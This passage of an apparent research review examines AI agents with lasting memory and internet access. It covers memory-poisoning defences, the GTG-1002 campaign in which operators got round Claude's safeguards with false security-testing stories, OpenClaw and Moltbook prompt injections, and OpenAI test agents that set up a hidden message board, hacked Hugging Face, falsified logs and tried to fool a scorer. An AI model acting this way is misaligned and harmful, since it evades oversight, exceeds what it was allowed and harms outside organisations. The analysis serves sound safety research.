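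| Simple warning | 96.8 | 94.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| Outside text marked as untrusted | 69.6 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 78.8 |
| Warning refined by automated search | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Refined warning, attack adapted to it | 2.6 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 64.6 | 25.2 |

The refined warning worked very well until the researchers adapted the attack to it. Even then, it protected Claude and Gemini completely and GPT-5.4 almost completely, and all the models still saved memories when users directly asked them to. Each model's weights stayed the same throughout, so changing the instructions was enough to remove most of the risk for some models, though not for Kimi. A separate model that scanned documents for hostile text before the assistant read them also performed well.

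Checks of this kind work best when a record looks harmful by itself. Gao and colleagues found that the checks stopped many direct attacks but often missed messages that the attacker had spread over several records, each of them plausible. The checks also often missed records that have no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing the end-of-month accounts.

To see why the first kind is hard to detect, the researchers measured what happens when they remove records from the context. Let Δ_i be the change in the model's response after they remove record i, and D_ij the change after they remove records i and j together. The interaction between the two records is

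Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − D_ij.

Suppose an attack needs both records, and a change from the harmful response to the safe one scores 1. Removing either record stops the attack, and so does removing both, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only the first record matters, Ω = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A filter that inspects each record as it arrives cannot detect an effect that depends on having both records together.

Another option is to check the records after retrieval, when they are together and the task is known. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks at the request and the retrieved records before the model replies. It caught 97% of the violations caused by memory in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar but, judging by its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. After a warning, the software can remove the suspect records or answer without memory, so frequent false alarms would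 remove much of the benefit of having a memory.

Defences can also limit what the agent can do. Lin and colleagues describe systems that prevent untrusted text from deciding which tools an agent uses, and others that restrict each tool with fixed rules. OpenAI's repair of the Mac app worked similarly. These limits do not depend on recognising the hostile memory, but they block only certain actions, so an agent that cannot send data to a stranger can still give its user biased advice.

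### Whether deleting the memory restores the old behaviour

Deleting all of a frozen model's stored memory should restore its old behaviour, because the weights have not changed. The controls without memory are consistent with this, including the coding model that refused nearly every harmful request when it had no stored strategies.

However, a complete reset removes everything useful that the agent has learned, so users will often want to delete only the bad records. This is much harder, because software may have copied their content into summaries, search indexes and new skills. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues on an agent that repeatedly built new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful skills that started the problem recovered little of the lost performance, while removing all the skills derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

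A system can keep a list of which records each summary came from and delete the summary when one of its sources is deleted. How much memory this removes depends on how much each summary covers. In a test of LinEra, one such system, deleting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four turns. With whole-session summaries, the system's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8.

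The agent may also have left text outside its official memory. Lin and colleagues report that Das and colleagues gave agents harmful goals through hidden instructions, and that the agents could save these goals for a later agent to pursue, even one built on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

This is close to what Habryka feared when he argued that a reset gives little protection if a model can leave text elsewhere. A developer who wants to undo what an agent has stored therefore has to check every place where it could write, including places nobody intended as memory. But the researchers supplied the goals, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would develop such goals by itself. In most of the other experiments, the memory software retrieved the text automatically.

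## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hostile operators used Claude Code, the company's agent program for software work, to break into other organisations' systems in 2025. The operators supplied the harmful goals, as researchers did in the experiments on planted memories, but they attacked real networks, whereas the researchers tested mostly in simulated environments.

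Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins, and a news report in the AI Incident Database gives the number as up to four. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, the hands-on steps of the attacks.

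### How the operators' system worked

The operators wrote software to coordinate the attack. After a person entered a target, the software split the job into small tasks, such as listing the services on a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The copies could run commands on remote machines and control a browser. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing security, which they reached through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software.

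The operators' software tracked each attack and controlled when it moved to the next stage. Claude also kept files on the services it had found, the credentials and data it had taken, and the attack's progress. These files served as external memory, so work could resume days later, even under a different operator.

The table compares the system with a bare model.

| Part of the work | Bare model | Operators' system |
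|---|---|---|
| Planning steps, writing code, judging stolen data | Can do this from text in its context | Used the same ability |
| Running commands and network tools | Can only write the command | Ran the command and returned the result |
| Continuing after a break of several days | Starts with an empty context | Reloaded saved records |
| Attacking several targets at once | Needs a person to manage each conversation | Ran many copies in parallel |

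The last three functions are of little use without the first. Anthropic's shorter post about the campaign lists intelligence, agency (working in a loop with little human input) and tools, and says each phase of the attack needed all three. It does not list memory, although the full report says the saved records let campaigns resume.

The operators got around Claude's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Habryka feared that a model would use outside text to get past a reset, but in this case people kept the plan outside the model, which made a copy of Claude that saw only one task less likely to recognise the attack. Separating the tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Claude also documented the progress of whole attacks. The false story about defensive testing probably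 mattered more for the copies that did this.

### Human decisions and invented findings

People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. Anthropic estimates that each campaign had perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

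Anthropic's accounts differ somewhat on how the data was extracted. In the full report's example of a database theft, Claude downloaded the results itself, with human approval at the end. In a later Anthropic analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) write that a person directed the final extraction. The two accounts may describe different break-ins.

Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not report whether false findings in the saved records misled later sessions.

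### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Reports of this kind usually include indicators of compromise (traces such as the addresses of the attacking computers), but Anthropic published none. Other organisations therefore could not check whether the same group had attacked them, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who found nothing in the report that defenders could act on and noted that existing products already detect the techniques. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called the account "made up".

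Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. SC Media separately objected that Anthropic had not explained how it identified the group and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday.

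Other critics doubted that Claude had worked so independently. Dan Tentler, a security researcher quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and nonsense. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still could not tell which tasks the AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in.

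Klein conceded much of this. People had built the coordinating software, which he called the hardest part of the system, and Claude waited for a person to review its scouting before continuing. He described the operation as "not fully automatic", but thought it would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

The 80–90% figure is easy to misread. It covers the tactical work but not the building of the system, and Anthropic derived it from the pace, number and pattern of requests without explaining how it counted. The office hours also suggest that people were a bottleneck, because a system that needed almost no supervision could have run through the night. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that the system had made thousands of requests per second. The peak was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

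Ars Technica also questioned the value of automation that succeeded against so few targets, and asked whether more human involvement would have worked better. Nobody has the comparison needed to answer this. But a method with a low success rate can still produce more break-ins if each attempt takes so few resources that attackers can try many more targets. For example, a hypothetical method that works on 13% of 30 targets produces about four break-ins, while one that works on 40% of five targets produces two.

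### What the operators could have done with a chatbot

The same people could have asked the same model for advice and code in a chat window, run the commands themselves, pasted the results back and kept their own notes. They had built the coordinating software, so they were evidently skilled, and they could probably have carried out the same kind of break-in this way, against fewer targets or over a longer period.

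The difference in time could be large. If a person needs one minute to carry out each step that Claude requests, 1,000 steps take nearly 17 hours, and the campaign generated thousands of requests at its peak. This calculation overstates the time saved, because an experienced hacker would skip many of those steps and have fewer false findings to check. Klein's estimate of ten people is a better guide, though it comes from the company that sells the model and nobody outside the company has tested it.

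States have long stolen passwords and secrets from companies and governments, so the campaign did not create a new kind of harm. Tools and saved records reduced the labour involved, which matters most to people who couldn't otherwise find or pay for it. A state can hire a team of hackers, so GTG-1002 is not the best case for judging how much tools and saved records add to an attacker's abilities.

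Earlier misuse gives a rough comparison. Klein told CyberScoop that in March 2025 hostile users were copying text out of a chatbot to build malware and phishing messages. That August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported a large extortion operation that used Claude Code. People still directed the work in the operations Anthropic disclosed that summer. GTG-1002 came to light a few weeks later. Access to tools was therefore not enough to produce GTG-1002's degree of autonomy. The operators' software made a difference, and Anthropic's models may also have improved in the meantime.

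Guru and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against the access argument. On a scale from 0 to 100, they scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. People who used only the chat interface had about the same risk profile as people who used the programming interface or agentic coding tools, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is surprising because the scoring method gave extra points for interfaces that can automate actions.

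The score combines signs of intent, skill, the model's contribution and actual or potential impact, so it does not measure damage. Anthropic also selected accounts whose activity it could describe in detail, and chat users may have been included only if their requests were unusually serious. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 attack techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used a similar number. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to its scaffolding, the software that let Claude chain those techniques together.

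### Misuse from December 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later groups that used stored records and network access in similar ways. The clearest example of memory use is GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations and included two undergraduates. Its system saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions, so each session could continue where an earlier one had stopped. It also saved the findings from each round of scouting and used them to add targets for the next round. Another 13 agents collected public military and government material on a schedule, with nobody present.

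A notebook could have held the same records, but a person would have had to read it and start the next round. Memory and network access together removed that step. Anthropic does not report how well the group would have done without the memory store.

The time saved is clearer in a case that Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One affiliate, using agents for nearly all of the work, broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

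The coordinating software has also become easier to get. Klein called it the hardest part of GTG-1002's system, but anyone can now download programs that do much of the same work, and several of the later groups used them. One French-speaking activist used stolen access keys to run a campaign against European political organisations and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. That is a higher proportion than GTG-1002 achieved, though the targets were different and may have been easier. An individual like this could not have hired ten people, so a campaign of that size might not have happened without this access.

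Memory files also helped people run several influence operations, which used fake accounts and news sites to spread political messages. The operators reused the same written doctrine across hundreds of sessions. Because they shared files of approved sources and rules, the people producing content did not have to coordinate or even know one another. Most of this content attracted little or no genuine engagement, so although the stored instructions made it easier to produce, they usually didn't make it persuasive.

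Anthropic adds two caveats that support the capability objection. None of the cyber operations depended on an entirely new technique, and a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious breaches, so severe harm does not require much autonomy. But a person can direct each step while Claude carries it out on the victim's network, so these breaches don't show that network access was unimportant.

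The role of capability is harder to judge. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, so attackers did the damage with weaker ones. But the stronger models also have extra safeguards against such use, so this finding may not mean that access matters more than capability. Klein told Reuters that models from a year earlier would have been worse at improving the software in drones and missiles, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*. This supports the capability objection for weapons work, where the model's main contribution is technical skill.

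Most of this evidence still comes from one company's observations of its own product. The 2026 report answers part of the earlier criticism by publishing indicators for several groups. It also notes that Microsoft had independently described one method used by a suspected Russian group, which stole data and delivered malware through hotel wifi.

Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases, but a ban does not delete what the operators have saved. Lists of targets and stolen credentials are ordinary text, so the operators can give them to another company's model or to an open one that nobody monitors. The credentials work until the victims change them.

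## OpenClaw and Moltbook: personal agents that keep memory and use the internet

The groups that misused Claude meant to do harm and had software built for that purpose. OpenClaw, the personal agent whose memory files Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested, gives ordinary people a similar combination of a model with fixed weights, saved files and internet access. This open-source software, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, was first released in November 2025 and became popular in early 2026.

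### Memory the agent can edit

The owner chooses a model from any provider and connects it to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) explains that when a message arrives, the gateway, a program on the owner's machine, collects the chat history, the agent's skills and the permitted tools, and sends them to the model. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, logins and services there.

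The agent's memory is a folder of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software saves to disk, and "there is no hidden state". The main files are:

- SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality and principles.
- AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md, which hold its working instructions.
- USER.md, which records the owner's preferences.
- MEMORY.md, which holds lasting facts and decisions.
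- Dated daily notes. A new session loads those from today and yesterday, and the agent has to search for older ones.

When a conversation grows too long for the context, the software shortens it, but first gives the model a silent extra turn to save anything important. Current versions also run a scheduled job called "dreaming" that moves useful facts from the daily notes to MEMORY.md.

The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions. The store M_t therefore contains the model's instructions as well as the facts it has learned, and a single edit can affect every later request. The owner can open the files and undo the edit.

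### Acting without a message from the owner

By default, the gateway starts the model every 30 minutes and prompts it to follow a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed phrase and the owner sees nothing. The agent can also schedule jobs for particular times.

Owners add abilities by installing skills, which combine a script with written instructions for using it. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection. The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and install more skills by itself.

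One skill connects the agent to Moltbook, a social site for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the skill has the agent add a line to HEARTBEAT.md telling it to fetch a page from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes "and follow it". Yang and colleagues had to trick their laboratory agents into returning to a hostile page, whereas the Moltbook skill sets up a similar loop openly. Whoever controls the Moltbook page can therefore give new instructions to every agent that has the skill.

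### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days it had posts announcing a religion, manifestos against humanity and what looked like plans for a private language. Many people took these as signs that machines were organising themselves.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz got into the site's database and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that only about 17,000 people owned them. Anyone could register huge numbers of agents with a simple program, and people could post directly while posing as agents. The counter on the home page later passed 2.8 million, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but registrations are a poor measure of activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found posts and comments from 55,932 accounts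 over fourteen days.

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from those that people were prompting. An agent on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas a person's prompts arrive irregularly. For each account Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts,

CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the average gap and σ its standard deviation. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a value below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% had a value above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and the rest were ambiguous.

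These percentages are rough. Suppose an agent checks the site at fixed times and posts with probability p at each check, with nobody prompting it. Then CoV = √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. An agent that posts at half of them scores 0.71 and counts as ambiguous. A long silence can raise the score even more. The site went offline for about 44 hours during the study, and unless the analysis leaves the shutdown out, an agent with 20 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap would score about 1.4. Li's method may therefore miss many autonomous agents. It can also mistake a person's script for an autonomous agent if the script posts on schedule.

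Other findings depend less on the exact cut-offs. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of each other. Li traced six of the phenomena that attracted attention, such as the religion, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent. Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents with memory and a meeting place develop dangerous plans of their own.

Researchers also disagree about whether the site changed the agents that used it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' writing changed only modestly and that feedback from others had little effect on it. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), however, cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles and towards the kinds of post that received votes. Because humans influenced so many of the accounts, neither result isolates what the agents learned from one another.

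### Moltbook's open database

Wiz got into Moltbook's database within minutes. The site's public code contained a database key, which is normal, but nobody had switched on the rules limiting what someone with that key could see or change. Anyone could read the login tokens of all 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. After a first repair, outsiders could still edit posts, and Wiz changed one to prove it. Moltbook closed the remaining holes about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

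This was an ordinary software fault and would have exposed the users of a human forum in the same way. Because the users were agents, an attacker could also have edited a popular post to include instructions for every agent that read it. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that Riegler and Gautam found 506 prompt injection attacks in a sample of about 22,600 posts and comments from the first three days. This is a count of attempts, so it doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

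### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the proposal. Willison (2026) reported on 12 February that the account replied with a link to a blog post it had published about him. In the post, which ran to about 1,100 words and contained factual errors, the account accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" (quoted by 404 Media). The account later posted an apology.

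The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder. Shambaugh published the owner's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had set up an OpenClaw agent with its own accounts and told it to schedule its own reminders to look for bugs in scientific software, propose fixes, answer comments and keep a blog. Most of the owner's messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the statement says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but this is apparently a slip, since it stands between two denials. The owner told the agent to "act more professional" after the criticism began, and left it running for six days after the post appeared.

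Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His main evidence is the account's activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours. He found that the post appeared eight hours into that stretch, too soon after the rejection for a person to have researched and written it unaided. This makes it very likely that an agent wrote the post, but the owner could still have sent a one-line order. The only independent record is the activity on GitHub.

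The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The file contained none of the tricks people normally use to get around safety training.

The file is relevant to the role of memory because the agent was invited to rewrite it. The owner did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared, and said the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. If the owner wrote the line, the file worked like the standing instructions that any chatbot can have, and lasting memory had little to do with the attack. If the agent added it, this would be an actual case of the change Herd warned about, in which a stored conclusion alters how a model applies its values. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which could show who added the line, but the owner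 supplied only the text. The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model wrote the post.

The role of write access is clearer. A chatbot could have written the same attack, but somebody would have had to publish it, and would probably have read it first. Ars Technica then published an article about the case with invented quotations from Shambaugh, which it later admitted were AI-generated. This error needed no agent, because people published the article. Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations because his blog blocked its access. If so, a lack of web access contributed to the error.

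### Agents of Chaos: two weeks of attempts to break six agents

Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents on separate cloud machines. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, and permission to run any command on their machines. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

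The paper describes eleven main cases, ten of them failures of some kind, and five more in which attacks did not work. The researchers wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, and they did not record every failed attempt.

The clearest failure involving memory was that of an agent named Ash. A researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" with special rules. When the researcher reminded Ash to check for a holiday, Ash sent another agent a message meant to make the other agent shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and shared the link with another agent without being asked.

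This attack needed a saved link, read access to a page that a stranger could change, and tools for acting on the new rules. Current versions of OpenClaw don't load memory files that they have marked as untrusted into the context at startup, which might have helped. But OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and tells owners to use approval settings and sandboxes for hard limits.

In another case, Ash was deceived partly because it lacked memory. A researcher changed their Discord name to that of Ash's owner, and Ash noticed because the researcher's account number had not changed. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, personality and tool settings. Checking the account number in every channel would have prevented this, and a saved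 warning might have too.

Other failures required no lasting memory at all:

- An agent refused to give a stranger a social security number from an email, but supplied the whole email, number included, when asked for that instead.
- Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine.
- A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email setup and reported the secret gone. The email was still on the provider's server.
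- Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, which is a modest amount of text for that period.

The agents also resisted some serious attacks. One refused to spread a post with hidden instructions for other agents and rejected more than 14 attempts to use fake administrator commands. Agents refused to forge an email's sender or to alter stored emails directly. Doug and Mira, which both used Claude, rejected a false claim that someone had stolen their owner's account, though they checked by messaging that same account.

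In one of the more encouraging cases, a researcher asked two agents with the same weights, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests formed a pattern, and Mira replied that it would stop complying. A shared channel can therefore spread caution as well as harmful instructions.

The most destructive failures involved agents using Kimi, but the Claude agents also carried out strangers' commands. The researchers did not try the same attacks on every agent, so the trial cannot show which model was safer.

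### Exposed installations and reported weaknesses

The best figures from ordinary use are counts of exposed installations. *ASTELD* (2026) cites scans from late March 2026 that found more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. Attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them, about 3%, using known methods. OpenClaw's designers meant the gateway to accept connections only from the owner's machine, but faulty settings, cloud hosting and some owners' deliberate choices put it online.

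An attacker can take over an exposed gateway without fooling the model, so this too is an ordinary software fault. But the attacker may then reach everything the agent can, including saved notes and logged-in accounts.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the weaknesses described in OpenClaw security reports. Access problems, such as weak logins and agents exceeding their permissions, made up 35.3%, exposure 18.4%, injection 16.7% and running unsafe code 11.7%. These are shares of reported weaknesses, so they do not show what proportion of users were harmed. One user reported that an agent had sent Discord and Instagram messages without permission.

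The table sets out what the main failures depended on.

| Failure | Lasting memory | Write access or commands | Ordinary software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook's open database | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Exposed OpenClaw gateways | Not needed, but adds to the loss | Not needed, but adds to the loss | Yes |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Needed only if the agent changed its own rules | Needed to publish | No |
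| Ash's "constitution" | Needed | Needed | No |
| False owner in a new channel | Its absence helped the attacker | Needed | Partly, a weak identity check |
| Emails given to strangers | Not needed | Needed to send the replies | Partly, no limit on who could ask |
| Ash's email reset | Not needed | Needed | Partly, no tool for deleting emails |

More of these failures therefore involved write access than lasting memory. This may be partly because a published attack or a deleted file is easier to notice than a gradual change in an agent's notes.

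### Many users and few documented severe harms

The best-documented harm from an OpenClaw agent to an outsider is still one defamatory blog post, which Shambaugh called the first case of its kind. If memory and internet access were enough to make a model dangerous, we might expect hundreds of thousands of these agents to have caused many disasters. This gives the capability objection some support, as does the behaviour of the agents in Shapira and colleagues' trial. Despite their wide permissions, those agents rarely started anything without detailed instructions and often got stuck while setting up their own tools. Bugs in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after an update fixed some of the bugs.

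However, the record would look much the same if a fair number of serious harms had gone unreported. If one in 10,000 of the exposed installations caused its owner a serious loss each month, there would be about 50 cases a month. Many of those owners might never connect a stolen password with their agent, especially since agents sometimes report success after failing, as Ash did with the email. Others would have little reason to come forward, and Rathbun's owner stayed anonymous. That case became public because the target already knew about OpenClaw, realised the author was an agent and had time to investigate.

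## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being asked to. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. OpenAI had given the agents no way to talk to one another and no direct access to the internet, but they got both by misusing a piece of software.

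*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

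The two reports give unusually detailed evidence of how a shared store can affect what agents do. But OpenAI had trained the main model while an earlier version of the store existed, so some of the agents' behavior in July may have come from their weights rather than the store.

### Notes in a package store, May to early July

OpenAI's agents often need to install software while they work. OpenAI ran a program called Artifactory that kept copies of software packages on the company's own network, so the agents could install them without going onto the internet. Many agents used it with the same login, in both training and tests. The login also let them write files, so they could leave notes for each other without hacking anything.

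On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it could not get. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

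By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time. A month later, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security alarm on 27 June led staff to the board, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

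The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, took the store offline on 5 July and replaced it the next day with a fresh copy without the old messages. It also removed the shared login and blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators. Tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how important the messages between agents were.

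### The break-in, 8–13 July

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Two models took part in what followed: an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work with other agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

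On 8 July, agents again found a way to leave messages in Artifactory, this time in folder names. The busiest board began late that evening, when an agent asked for ideas after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scoring software would have accepted the flag without checking how they had obtained it. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed there would be such a check, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool it.

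This search led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and take control of parts of its network. They also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. About 700 agents took part.

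OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn about the scorer or get its code, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

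Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, still not knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, while investigating an alarm about a break-in to its own systems, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

### What the shared store did

Agents used the board to share credentials and methods. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server. A second agent did the same and posted instructions, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in. The share of the board's active agents that had taken part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential from the board to read ten rows of protected data.

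The agent that found the logins was apparently responding to a request on the board, so the shared store affected what agents looked for as well as who could use the results. In the earlier password example, the store did not help anyone search.

Work also continued after the agent that started it was gone. The founder of the main board had a limited budget. About ten hours after its first message, a new agent appeared with the same task and far more budget left. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, which the new agent used to skip work already done. Some agents left small scripts to send information to the board after their runs ended. Technical faults sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent context, but its posts survived and helped it remember its work. The investigators found one agent puzzling over messages it had written but could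 not remember sending.

Finally, the board let the agents divide up the work. The agent that took over the founder's notes went on to coordinate hundreds of others, and in its active periods it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents agreed on words for claiming a job, asking others to wait and objecting to a plan. They also recruited volunteers with little budget left for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task but might teach the others something. An agent working alone would have had to give up its own task to run such an experiment, with no other agent to use the result.

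The coordination was often poor. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Some agents wrongly predicted when the next wave of technical faults would arrive and persuaded others to hurry their work. The most damaging mistake was the belief about the scorer, which the founder passed on to its successor and which shaped most of the work that followed. A shared store can mislead hundreds of agents at once, in the same way that Xu and colleagues found an agent's own stored experience can mislead it.

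The messages also worked much like prompt injections, since agents acted on requests that no user had made. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched about 1,300 agent records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. But on one occasion, an agent asked on the board for permission to email a researcher from a hijacked account, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

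### Could one agent have done it alone?

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability would probably not have reached. Their examples are building easier versions of the test programs, extracting information about the scorer, developing tools for falsifying records, and setting up shared internet access and monitoring. They say they would need further experiments to be sure how hard these milestones were. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and some of their coordination may have distracted them from their goals.

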